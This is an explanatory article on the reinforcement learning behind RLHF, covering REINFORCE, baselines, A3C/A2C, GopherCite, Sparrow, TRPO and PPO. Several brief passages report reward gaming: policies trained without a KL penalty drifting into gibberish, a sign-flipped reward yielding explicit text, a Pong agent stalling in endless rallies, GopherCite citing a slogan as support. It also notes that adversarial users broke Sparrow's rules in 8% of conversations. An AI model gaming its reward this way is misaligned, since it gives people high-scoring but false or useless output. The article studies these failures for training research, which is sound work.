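# PPO and A3C in reinforcement learning from human feedback

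## What does it mean to train a language model against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, train a second network (the reward model) on those judgements to give each answer a single score, and then alter the language model so that its answers score higher. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) are policy-gradient algorithms that can perform this last step. They sample outputs and increase the probability of those that score better than expected. RLHF is now one of several training methods used after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it beside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where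 a check, such as comparison with a known answer, supplies the score.

### The language model as a policy

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. The episode is the finished response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses this setup to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Each token is one time step, the episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token, and the only reward is a score for the whole summary, with no discount for the delay.

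The probability of a response y to a prompt x is then a product over its T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

Training a language model against a learned reward is an unusual reinforcement learning problem compared with robotics or video games. The environment is deterministic, because the next state is the existing text plus the chosen token. In the standard set-up, the response also has no influence on which prompt comes next. It is therefore as valid to treat the whole response as one action with one reward, called a bandit problem, as to treat each token as an action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's instruction-following model InstructGPT, uses the bandit description. The probability of a response is the same under both descriptions, but the choice matters when an algorithm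 assigns credit to individual tokens.

### From demonstrations to a score

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning on prompts paired with good written answers teaches it to answer instead. This uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the code usually masks the prompt so that only the answer counts toward the loss. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model discussed below.

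Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on supervised training with more demonstrations. The imitation loss makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the less expected of two synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. And when the model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier mistakes, which were not in the training data. Their results support this argument. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model about ten times larger.

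The human feedback takes the form of comparisons because absolute scores proved inconsistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing samples. Comparisons are easier to give consistently, though still noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four samples, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time (chance would give 25%). InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

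The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y). To connect that number to the comparisons, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between them:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

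Choosing the scores that make the observed judgements most probable gives the loss for one pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The size of the gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, so the comparisons it got badly wrong change the model most.

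The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The arbitrary zero point causes trouble for the simplest version of the training algorithm.

The main reason to use a learned reward instead of live human judges is that it can score many more responses. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels per task but sampled two million responses while training the policy. The drawback is that the policy trains against an approximation of human judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a cross-validation test in which reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time,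 slightly less than the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

### The objective

With a reward model in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model π_ref and grows as the two come apart. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Equivalently, each response earns an adjusted reward R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which PPO implementations usually charge token by token.

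Without the reward term, the best possible policy would be the reference model, so training would only teach the policy to imitate it. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL term guards against two problems. The policy could collapse onto a single kind of high-scoring response, or it could drift towards text unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean very little.

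The drift is not hypothetical. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model continued a love story with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Swapping the penalty for a plain bonus for randomness also produced gibberish. They also ran the opposite experiment by accident, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the pull towards natural language stayed in force. The model wrote fluent text and made it as bad as possible. Labellers had instructions to mark sexually explicit continuations very low, so it soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. (The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.)

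The objective has an exact solution, which shows the effect of β. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their scores are one point apart, the optimal policy at β = 1 picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its score.

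### Getting a gradient past the sampled text

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which traces how a small change in each parameter changes the loss through a chain of smooth steps. The reward model is also a neural network, but backpropagation can't carry its score back to the policy because the text between them consists of sampled tokens. A small change in a policy parameter might raise a token's probability from 0.300 to 0.301, but the token already drawn stays the same, so its score doesn't change and there is no gradient to pass back.

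Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, discussed backpropagating through a random number generator. This works if the output is a smooth function of the parameters and some separate noise, as when a normal sample is computed as the mean plus the standard deviation times noise. It fails in general for a unit that outputs 0 or 1, and choosing a token is also a discrete choice, among tens of thousands of options. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes one workaround for models that fill in masked positions instead of writing left to right. The reward model receives a blend of sampled tokens and continuous stand-ins so that a gradient can flow. The paper reports that earlier attempts of this sort sacrificed either the reliability of the score or the accuracy of the gradient.

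Computing the average reward exactly is also infeasible, because there are too many possible continuations to sum over. GPT-2, the model Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^112 possible 24-token continuations.

Policy-gradient methods get round the problem with a piece of school calculus. Write θ for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. For a given prompt, the expected reward and its gradient are

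J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

∇J(θ) = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

with the sums running over all possible responses. This is correct but useless, since nobody can evaluate the sum, and it is not an average that sampling could estimate. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting,

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The gradient of the expected reward can now be written as an average over the policy's own responses. To estimate it, we sample responses, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability (the direction that makes that response more likely), and take the mean. Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the estimator works for discrete samples and needs only the value of the reward,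 not its derivative. The reward could therefore come from a unit test or a human rater.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the log of a product is a sum, so ∇log π(y | x) splits into one term per token and ordinary software can compute it. But every term is multiplied by the same reward r, including the terms for tokens that made the response worse. Williams found in simulations that the multi-step version was especially slow to learn, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

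### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE is right on average and can be wildly wrong on any one sample. The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward. This leaves the mean gradient alone, because

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(1) = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response, or b could not come out of the sum. (The same identity explains why code can treat the KL part of R as a plain number, even though it contains the policy: the extra term that differentiating it produces averages to zero.)

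A small example shows how the subtraction helps. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 11. The policy has one parameter, a logit θ, with π(A) = σ(θ). At θ = 0, each response has probability 0.5. The derivative of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5, and that of log π(B) is −π(A) = −0.5.

| Sampled response | Reward | Derivative of log π | Gradient, no baseline | Gradient, baseline 10.5 |
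|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +0.5 | +5 | −0.25 |
| B | 11 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −0.25 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

B is better, so θ should fall, and on average it does in both columns. Without the baseline, though, drawing A pushes θ hard in the wrong direction because its reward of 10 is positive. The standard deviation of a single-sample gradient is then 5.25, which is 21 times the signal, so it would take an average over 441 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With the baseline, either draw gives exactly the right step, so the variance is zero.

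The reward's arbitrary zero point can inflate the raw gradients. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but the raw gradients become +55 and −55.5. The baseline rises to 110.5, so the gradients computed with it stay the same.

Variance here means the variance of the gradient estimate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns against confusing it with reward variance, the spread of scores among the policy's responses. Using a baseline does not change reward variance.

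The variance cancels completely here only because there are two responses and one parameter. The average reward is also not always the best baseline. If the policy already favours A with probability 0.9, the average is 10.1, but the baseline that removes the variance is 10.9. With realistic numbers of responses, some noise always remains, and the average reward is still a good baseline that is easy to compute. Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines, but reported that in simulations an adaptive one greatly sped up learning and sometimes changed the outcome. Without a baseline, a learner with two actions can settle permanently on the worse one, even though its expected update always favours the better one.

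The simplest form of the advantage is the reward minus the expected reward, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected in that state. The expected reward can come from a running average of past rewards or from a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the text so far.

### On-policy and off-policy samples

The REINFORCE formula averages over responses sampled from the current policy. Training on these samples is called on-policy, while training on samples from another policy, including an older version of the same one, is called off-policy. Strictly, existing rollouts (the sampled responses used for training) become off-policy after a single update, because the update changes the policy.

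Reusing old samples requires a correction. Suppose that the two-response policy has moved from π(A) = 0.5 to π(A) = 0.4. The old batch contains too many As, so each A should count 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 times and each B 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times. This weight is called the probability ratio, and it equals the current policy's probability of an action divided by that of the policy that sampled it. The weighting corrects the mean, but ratios far from 1 let a few samples dominate the update. Policy-gradient methods therefore work from recent samples, whereas algorithms such as deep Q-networks, as Lambert notes, store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it. A language model must generate whole responses token by token to provide fresh samples before each round of updates.

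## What is A3C, and how far was it used to train models on human preferences?

Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the policy at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and uses a critic to supply the baseline. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for video games and simulated control tasks. Researchers later trained models on human preferences, including two large language models at DeepMind, using the synchronous form, A2C, which has the same update rule but makes the copies wait for one another before each update.

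### Actor and critic

The actor is the policy. The critic is a function V(s) that estimates the total future reward from state s under the current policy. It provides a separate baseline for each state, because a single average would be a poor baseline for both winning and losing positions.

Games pay out rewards along the way, and a game can last thousands of steps. A3C counts the actual rewards for k steps and lets the critic estimate the rest:

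A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

This is the n-step advantage estimate. The discount γ, which Mnih and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. With k = 1, the estimate depends heavily on the critic, and a reward affects the values of earlier states only after many rounds of updates. A large k adds the randomness of every later action. An error in V(s_t) doesn't change the average gradient, because V(s_t) serves only as a baseline, but an error in V(s_{t+k}) biases it, because the action at time t helped determine that later state.

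The critic learns by regression. Write R for everything in the formula except the last term, − V(s_t). The critic's loss is then

(R − V(s_t))²

so the same quantity trains both parts: R − V(s_t) tells the actor how far to raise or lower the probability of the action, and tells the critic how far off its estimate was.

A3C adds an entropy bonus to the actor's objective. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With four actions it is 1.39 when all are equally likely and about 0.17 when one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The actor's full gradient is

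∇log π(a_t | s_t) (R − V(s_t)) + β ∇H(π(· | s_t))

where β, here 0.01 for Atari, sets the size of the bonus. (This β is unrelated to the price of the KL penalty, which uses the same letter.) According to Mnih and colleagues, the bonus improves exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on one action that is not the best.

For Atari games, the actor and critic were one network. Shared layers processed the screen, then one output gave the action probabilities and another gave V(s).

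### One worker's loop

The original system ran on a single machine with 16 processor threads. Each thread was a worker with its own copy of the game, and all of them updated one shared set of weights. A worker repeats these steps:

1. Copy the shared weights.
2. Play with that copy for up to t_max steps (five in the Atari experiments), or until the game ends.
3. Set R to zero if the game ended, and otherwise to the critic's estimate for the state it has reached.
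4. Go back through the steps from last to first. At each one, replace R with the step's reward plus γR, and add the actor's and critic's gradients to a running total.
5. Apply the total to the shared weights, without locking them.

Suppose a worker plays three steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last, and the critic values the state it has reached at 0.4. Working backwards gives:

| Step | Reward | V(s) | R | Advantage |
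|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 1.396 | +0.596 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.99 × 1.396 = 1.382 | +0.782 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 × 1.382 = 1.368 | +0.868 |

All three actions become more likely, although the first two produced no immediate reward. The last step uses a one-step estimate and the first step uses a three-step estimate, so k varies within the segment.

Leaving out the locks saves time, but one worker can then overwrite part of another's update. Adding up gradients over several steps makes this rarer. Other workers have usually changed the shared weights since step 1, so the gradient applied in step 5 is slightly out of date.

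The parallel workers also serve the same purpose as a replay buffer. Successive frames of a game look much alike, so updates from a single player are strongly correlated, and the mix of situations shifts as play goes on. Deep Q-networks deal with both problems by sampling at random from a replay buffer, but the buffer takes memory and restricts the choice to off-policy algorithms. Sixteen parallel workers are likely to be at different points in the game, so their combined updates cover a variety of states at any moment. The data is also fresh, so an on-policy method such as actor-critic can use it.

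### How well A3C played

Mnih and colleagues tested A3C on 57 Atari games, after tuning its settings on six of them. The scores below are human-normalised, so 100% matches a human player. Prioritized DQN, the strongest earlier method by both measures, is a deep Q-network that replays important experiences more often. The LSTM version of A3C adds a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next.

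| Method | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C, feedforward | 1 day, 16 CPU cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C, feedforward | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C, LSTM | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the best mean score across 57 games, in half the training time and without a GPU, but it did not have the best median. It often did very well, but it had no clear lead on the typical game. A few very high scores can raise the mean. On Star Gunner, for example, the LSTM version scored about 165,000, against 52,000 for Prioritized DQN. On the driving game Enduro, every version of A3C scored about −82, while Prioritized DQN scored 1,884.

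A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times faster with 16 threads than with one, averaged over seven games. One-step Q-learning in the same framework sped up 24.1 times, more than the number of threads, because it also needed less data when more workers ran. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the extra threads reducing the bias of one-step methods. A3C also tolerated a wide range of learning rates and starting weights. In 50 runs on each of five games, with both varied, almost no run with a reasonable learning rate ended with a score of zero.

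None of these experiments isolates the asynchrony. They show that parallel workers help, but workers can run in parallel and still update together.

### A2C: the same update, with waiting

A2C waits for every worker to finish its segment, averages over all of them, and makes one update. OpenAI reported in a 2017 post that its A2C implementation performed better than its asynchronous ones, and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchrony helped. A2C was also more cost-effective on machines with a single GPU.

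The hardware explains much of this. GPUs are fast when they process large batches, but A3C produces small ones, since each worker looks up one action at a time and trains on five steps. In *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*, Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues (2016) note that a straightforward GPU implementation of A3C leaves the GPU mostly idle and runs no faster than a CPU. They kept the workers asynchronous but put a single copy of the network on the GPU. Workers placed requests and experience in queues, and the GPU took batches from them. This generated and consumed training data about 6 times faster than their CPU version for small networks and about 45 times faster for larger ones.

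However, the queues introduced a lag, so by the time the GPU trained on an action, the policy might have changed and the action's probability might have dropped almost to zero. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so a tiny π can produce a huge update. Babaeizadeh and colleagues added a small constant inside the logarithm to cap this, and found that larger training batches made learning steadier, though very large ones slowed it down. Asynchronous training of language models has to handle the same lag. A synchronous system avoids it, because no update can happen between sampling a batch and training on it.

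A3C's original layout is also impractical for large language models because every worker would need its own full copy of the weights. One of the models discussed below has 280 billion parameters spread over 128 accelerator chips.

### Atari games from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used A2C to train agents to play seven Atari games without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the predicted rewards summed over each clip, and used A2C to train the policy on the predicted rewards. For simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method.

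Although the system played, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model asynchronously, it updated the policy with A2C, not A3C. The researchers chose policy gradients because they wanted an algorithm that could cope with a changing reward model. They also normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' zero point.

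With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy learned substantially on most games, with uneven results. The researchers compared human labels with synthetic ones, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true score. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. On Breakout and Space Invaders synthetic labels never matched it. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and on Qbert the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. (The short clips from that game may have been confusing to judge.)

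In Enduro, however, the policy trained on human labels outperformed A3C trained on the real score. A3C fails there because random exploration rarely gets the car past another car, so it receives almost no reward. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing, which gave the policy a signal to learn from. The human-label results come from one run per game, so the exact rankings are uncertain. In a further test on Enduro, the policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars, which the game's score does not reward.

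The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal from the early clips. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless identical rallies.

The paper also estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing time, for about a day on a machine with 16 CPUs and one GPU. Providing 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, so labels had become cheap enough that computing cost nearly as much.

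### Translation with simulated ratings

In the same year, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) used A2C to train a translation model. During this stage, the model received one score for each translation it produced and was not given correct translations. The scores came from BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, rather than from human raters. The researchers could distort these scores to imitate human ratings.

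Since the only reward comes at the end, the n-step formula becomes simpler. With no discount and k running to the last word, the term V(s_{t+k}) disappears and the advantage of each word is

R − V(x, y_{<t})

where R is the score of the finished translation and V is the critic's forecast from the source sentence x and the words so far. The critic, a separate network of the same design as the translator, learned by minimising the squared difference between its forecast at every position and the final score.

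Subtracting the critic's forecast from the score can assign blame more accurately than giving every word the same reward. Suppose a translation scores 0.3, and the critic forecasts 0.4 until a bad word lowers the forecast to 0.25. The bad word has an advantage of −0.1. The words after it have an advantage of +0.05, because the final score was higher than the lowered forecast. But the good words before it also have −0.1, so the credit is still approximate.

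The researchers had first tried a critic that gave a value to every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such a critic tends to overestimate words the policy rarely picks. V(s) averages over the policy's choices, so these words barely affect it, and the network that computes it is smaller.

One pass of A2C raised average sentence-level BLEU, the reward it was trained on, by 2.82 points (from 38.26) for German to English and by 1.08 (from 32.79) for Chinese to English. A pass of supervised training on the same sentences, with the correct translations, added less than 0.4 in both cases. Most of A2C's advantage disappeared on unseen text, scored by BLEU over the whole test set. There, A2C gained 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese, while supervised training gained 1.48 and 1.18. When the starting model was weak, supervised training did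 clearly better on this test for both languages.

Some distortions of the ratings had little effect. Rounding the scores to six levels made no difference, and most simulated harsh or generous raters reduced the gain in sentence score by less than a tenth. Random disagreement reduced the gain most; it fell by about 30% when Nguyen and colleagues matched the noise to the spread of real people's ratings. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (2018) later used their algorithm as a baseline for French to English, again with simulated ratings.

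### GopherCite

DeepMind applied A2C to much larger models and real human judgements. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. DeepMind trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs.

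The policy started from a supervised model and trained on the loss

α × KL + (1 − α) × (A2C loss)

where KL is the divergence between the policy's next-token distribution and that of the supervised model. Ziegler and colleagues had instead subtracted the KL cost from the reward. The final run used α = 0.1, so the A2C loss had nine times the weight of the KL term. The critic was a small network on top of the policy's last layer that predicted the final reward at every token, without a discount. To save memory, Menick and colleagues froze the first 48 of the model's 80 layers.

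They then measured how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported, using filtered subsets of two datasets. Answers in Natural Questions are mostly short facts, while those in ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") are explanations. The table gives 90% confidence intervals. In the reranked rows, the model generated many answers and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
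|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| After RL, first answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| After RL, reranked | 74.8% ± 6.7 (best of 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (best of 16) |

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points on both datasets. The datasets have only 115 and 121 questions, so the intervals overlap and neither gain is conclusive on its own, but the two results are consistent. Reranking the supervised model's answers helped much more, but it required the model to write 64 answers to every question.

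Combining RL with reranking didn't work well on Natural Questions, where reranking the supervised model's answers beat reranking the RL model's. Menick and colleagues suggest two causes. RL training had made the policy's answers less varied, so reranking had fewer distinct answers to choose from. Training had also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may have tuned the model towards longer explanations. On ELI5, the RL model stayed ahead whatever the number of samples.

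An answer can score high on this measure and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported.

### Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model that could search the web. They describe their algorithm as batched synchronous A2C, "or equivalently REINFORCE with baseline". The two are equivalent here for the same reason as in translation. Each reply has one undiscounted reward at the end, so the n-step estimate reduces to the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

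They also replaced A3C's entropy bonus with a KL penalty, weighted at 0.2. In a language model, an entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in context. Ziegler and colleagues had already got gibberish from a similar bonus. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so it preserves variety only where the original model had it.

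Sparrow's reward combined several judgements. Preference models scored how much people would like a reply, and a rule model estimated the probability that it kept each of a list of rules, such as not making threats or claiming to have a body:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

Preference scores have no fixed range and rule scores lie between 0 and 1, so one could outweigh the other if the raw numbers were added. Glaese and colleagues therefore normalised each score with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them.

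Training needed the policy, its critic, a frozen copy of the original model and three reward models in memory at once, all built from the same 70-billion-parameter network. The researchers combined them into what they call a hydra. All six models shared the first 64 of 80 layers, which were frozen. The policy and critic also shared one version of the last 16 layers, while the other four models each had their own. The hydra therefore had 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers, compared with 400 for five separate networks.

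Sparrow's replies could affect later prompts, unlike responses in the usual set-up. If a reply was valid and scored well enough, the researchers added it to the conversation and returned the conversation to the pool of prompts. The model then wrote the next turn, either as the user or as itself. Other prompts came from human conversations, ELI5 and a language model that generated hostile questions. The update still treated every turn as a separate episode, so a reply got no credit for its effect on later turns. The samples were slightly off-policy because the sampler left out unlikely tokens, and the researchers did not correct for this.

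When people deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure is for the whole system, which also reranked eight candidate replies, and supervised training alone had already reduced violations. The choice of rewards clearly mattered, though. Training on preference scores alone made replies more popular but increased rule-breaking, and adding the rule scores and hostile prompts reduced violations again. Violations did not fall for every rule. Sparrow still gave medical and legal advice and repeated stereotypes, partly because it found web pages that seemed to support them.

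## How does PPO limit the size of each policy update?

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so discarding a batch after one step, as A2C does, is wasteful. But a batch reflects only the policy that produced it. Suppose a token happened to appear in one good response. The first gradient step makes it somewhat more likely, which is reasonable, but a hundred more steps on the same batch could push its probability close to 1 based on that one sample.

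### The surrogate objective

To reuse a batch, PPO weights each sample by the probability ratio introduced earlier, written here as

ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where π_old is the policy that sampled the batch. It stays fixed while π changes. The surrogate objective is the average of the ratio times the advantage:

L = E[ ρ_t A_t ]

At the start every ratio is 1. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, the first gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

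On later steps, the ratio corrects only partly for the change in the policy. It accounts for how often the new policy would choose a token after the preceding text, but not for how often the new policy would write that text. If the policy starts opening its answers differently, the old batch provides little information about what follows the new openings. The advantages are also out of date, because they estimate how good each token is when the old policy finishes the response. L also doesn't discourage large changes, because it always favours a higher ratio when the advantage is positive and a lower ratio when it is negative.

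### TRPO: a hard limit on divergence

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far the surrogate can be trusted. They measured the change in the policy by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If D is the largest total variation in any state and A_max the largest absolute advantage, then

true performance ≥ surrogate estimate − 4γ A_max D² / (1 − γ)²

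If the old and new policies choose different actions with probability D at each step, the surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ. It is wrong only if they differ at least twice, so the error grows with the square of D.

The bound is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 39,600 × A_max × D², while the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 200 × A_max × D. The guarantee therefore runs out at D ≈ 0.005, when the policy has moved half a percent of its probability. (With no discount, as in the language models described above, the formula gives no guarantee at all.)

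Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) uses the same idea without the guarantee. It maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, set at 0.01 in the robot experiments. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which measures the total distance from the reference model, this limit applies separately to each batch's update.

Schulman and colleagues chose a hard limit for TRPO because they could not find a penalty coefficient that worked reliably. In their tests on simulated robots, TRPO solved all four tasks, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the two easier ones but never learned to make the hopping and walking robots move forward.

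To enforce the limit, TRPO approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the parameters, then uses the iterative conjugate gradient method to find the best direction. Ten iterations were enough, but each takes about as much computation as a gradient, so they account for over 90% of the computation in a naive implementation. Using a tenth of the data for these iterations reduces the extra work to about one gradient computation. TRPO then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without that check, it occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

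So the amount of computation was manageable, at least for those networks, which had at most 33,500 parameters. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) also objected that TRPO was complicated and did not work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) or with layers shared between actor and critic. They wanted a method that needed only ordinary gradient steps.

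### The clipped objective

PPO maximises

E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

The clip function leaves the ratio ρ_t unchanged when it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to ratios outside this range.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
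|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the ratio |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the ratio |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

In the first row, a good action is already 50% more likely than when the policy sampled it. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so this sample contributes no gradient. The same happens in the last row, where a bad action is already half as likely.

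In the middle rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. This can happen because all actions share the same parameters, so an update driven by other samples can also change this action's probability. The minimum selects the unclipped term here, so the gradient still pushes the probability back. Without the minimum, the objective would be the clipped term alone, and all four gradients would be zero. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

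Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms also keeps the objective from exceeding the unclipped surrogate. Moving the ratio beyond the clipping range has no further effect on the objective when it would improve it, but has its full effect when it would make it worse.

In each PPO iteration, parallel workers collect a batch with the current policy and compute advantages, usually by generalised advantage estimation, which blends n-step estimates of different lengths. The algorithm makes several passes through the batch in small pieces, updating the policy after each piece, and then collects a new batch. For the robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues made ten passes through 2,048 time steps in pieces of 64, which gave 320 updates per batch, compared with 12 for Atari. Clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch, because every ratio is still 1.

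### The adaptive KL penalty

The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. It subtracts β × KL(π_old ‖ π) from the surrogate objective and adjusts β after each batch. β doubles if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. The divergence occasionally misses the target by a wide margin, but the adjustments to β soon correct this.

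### The original evidence for PPO

Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

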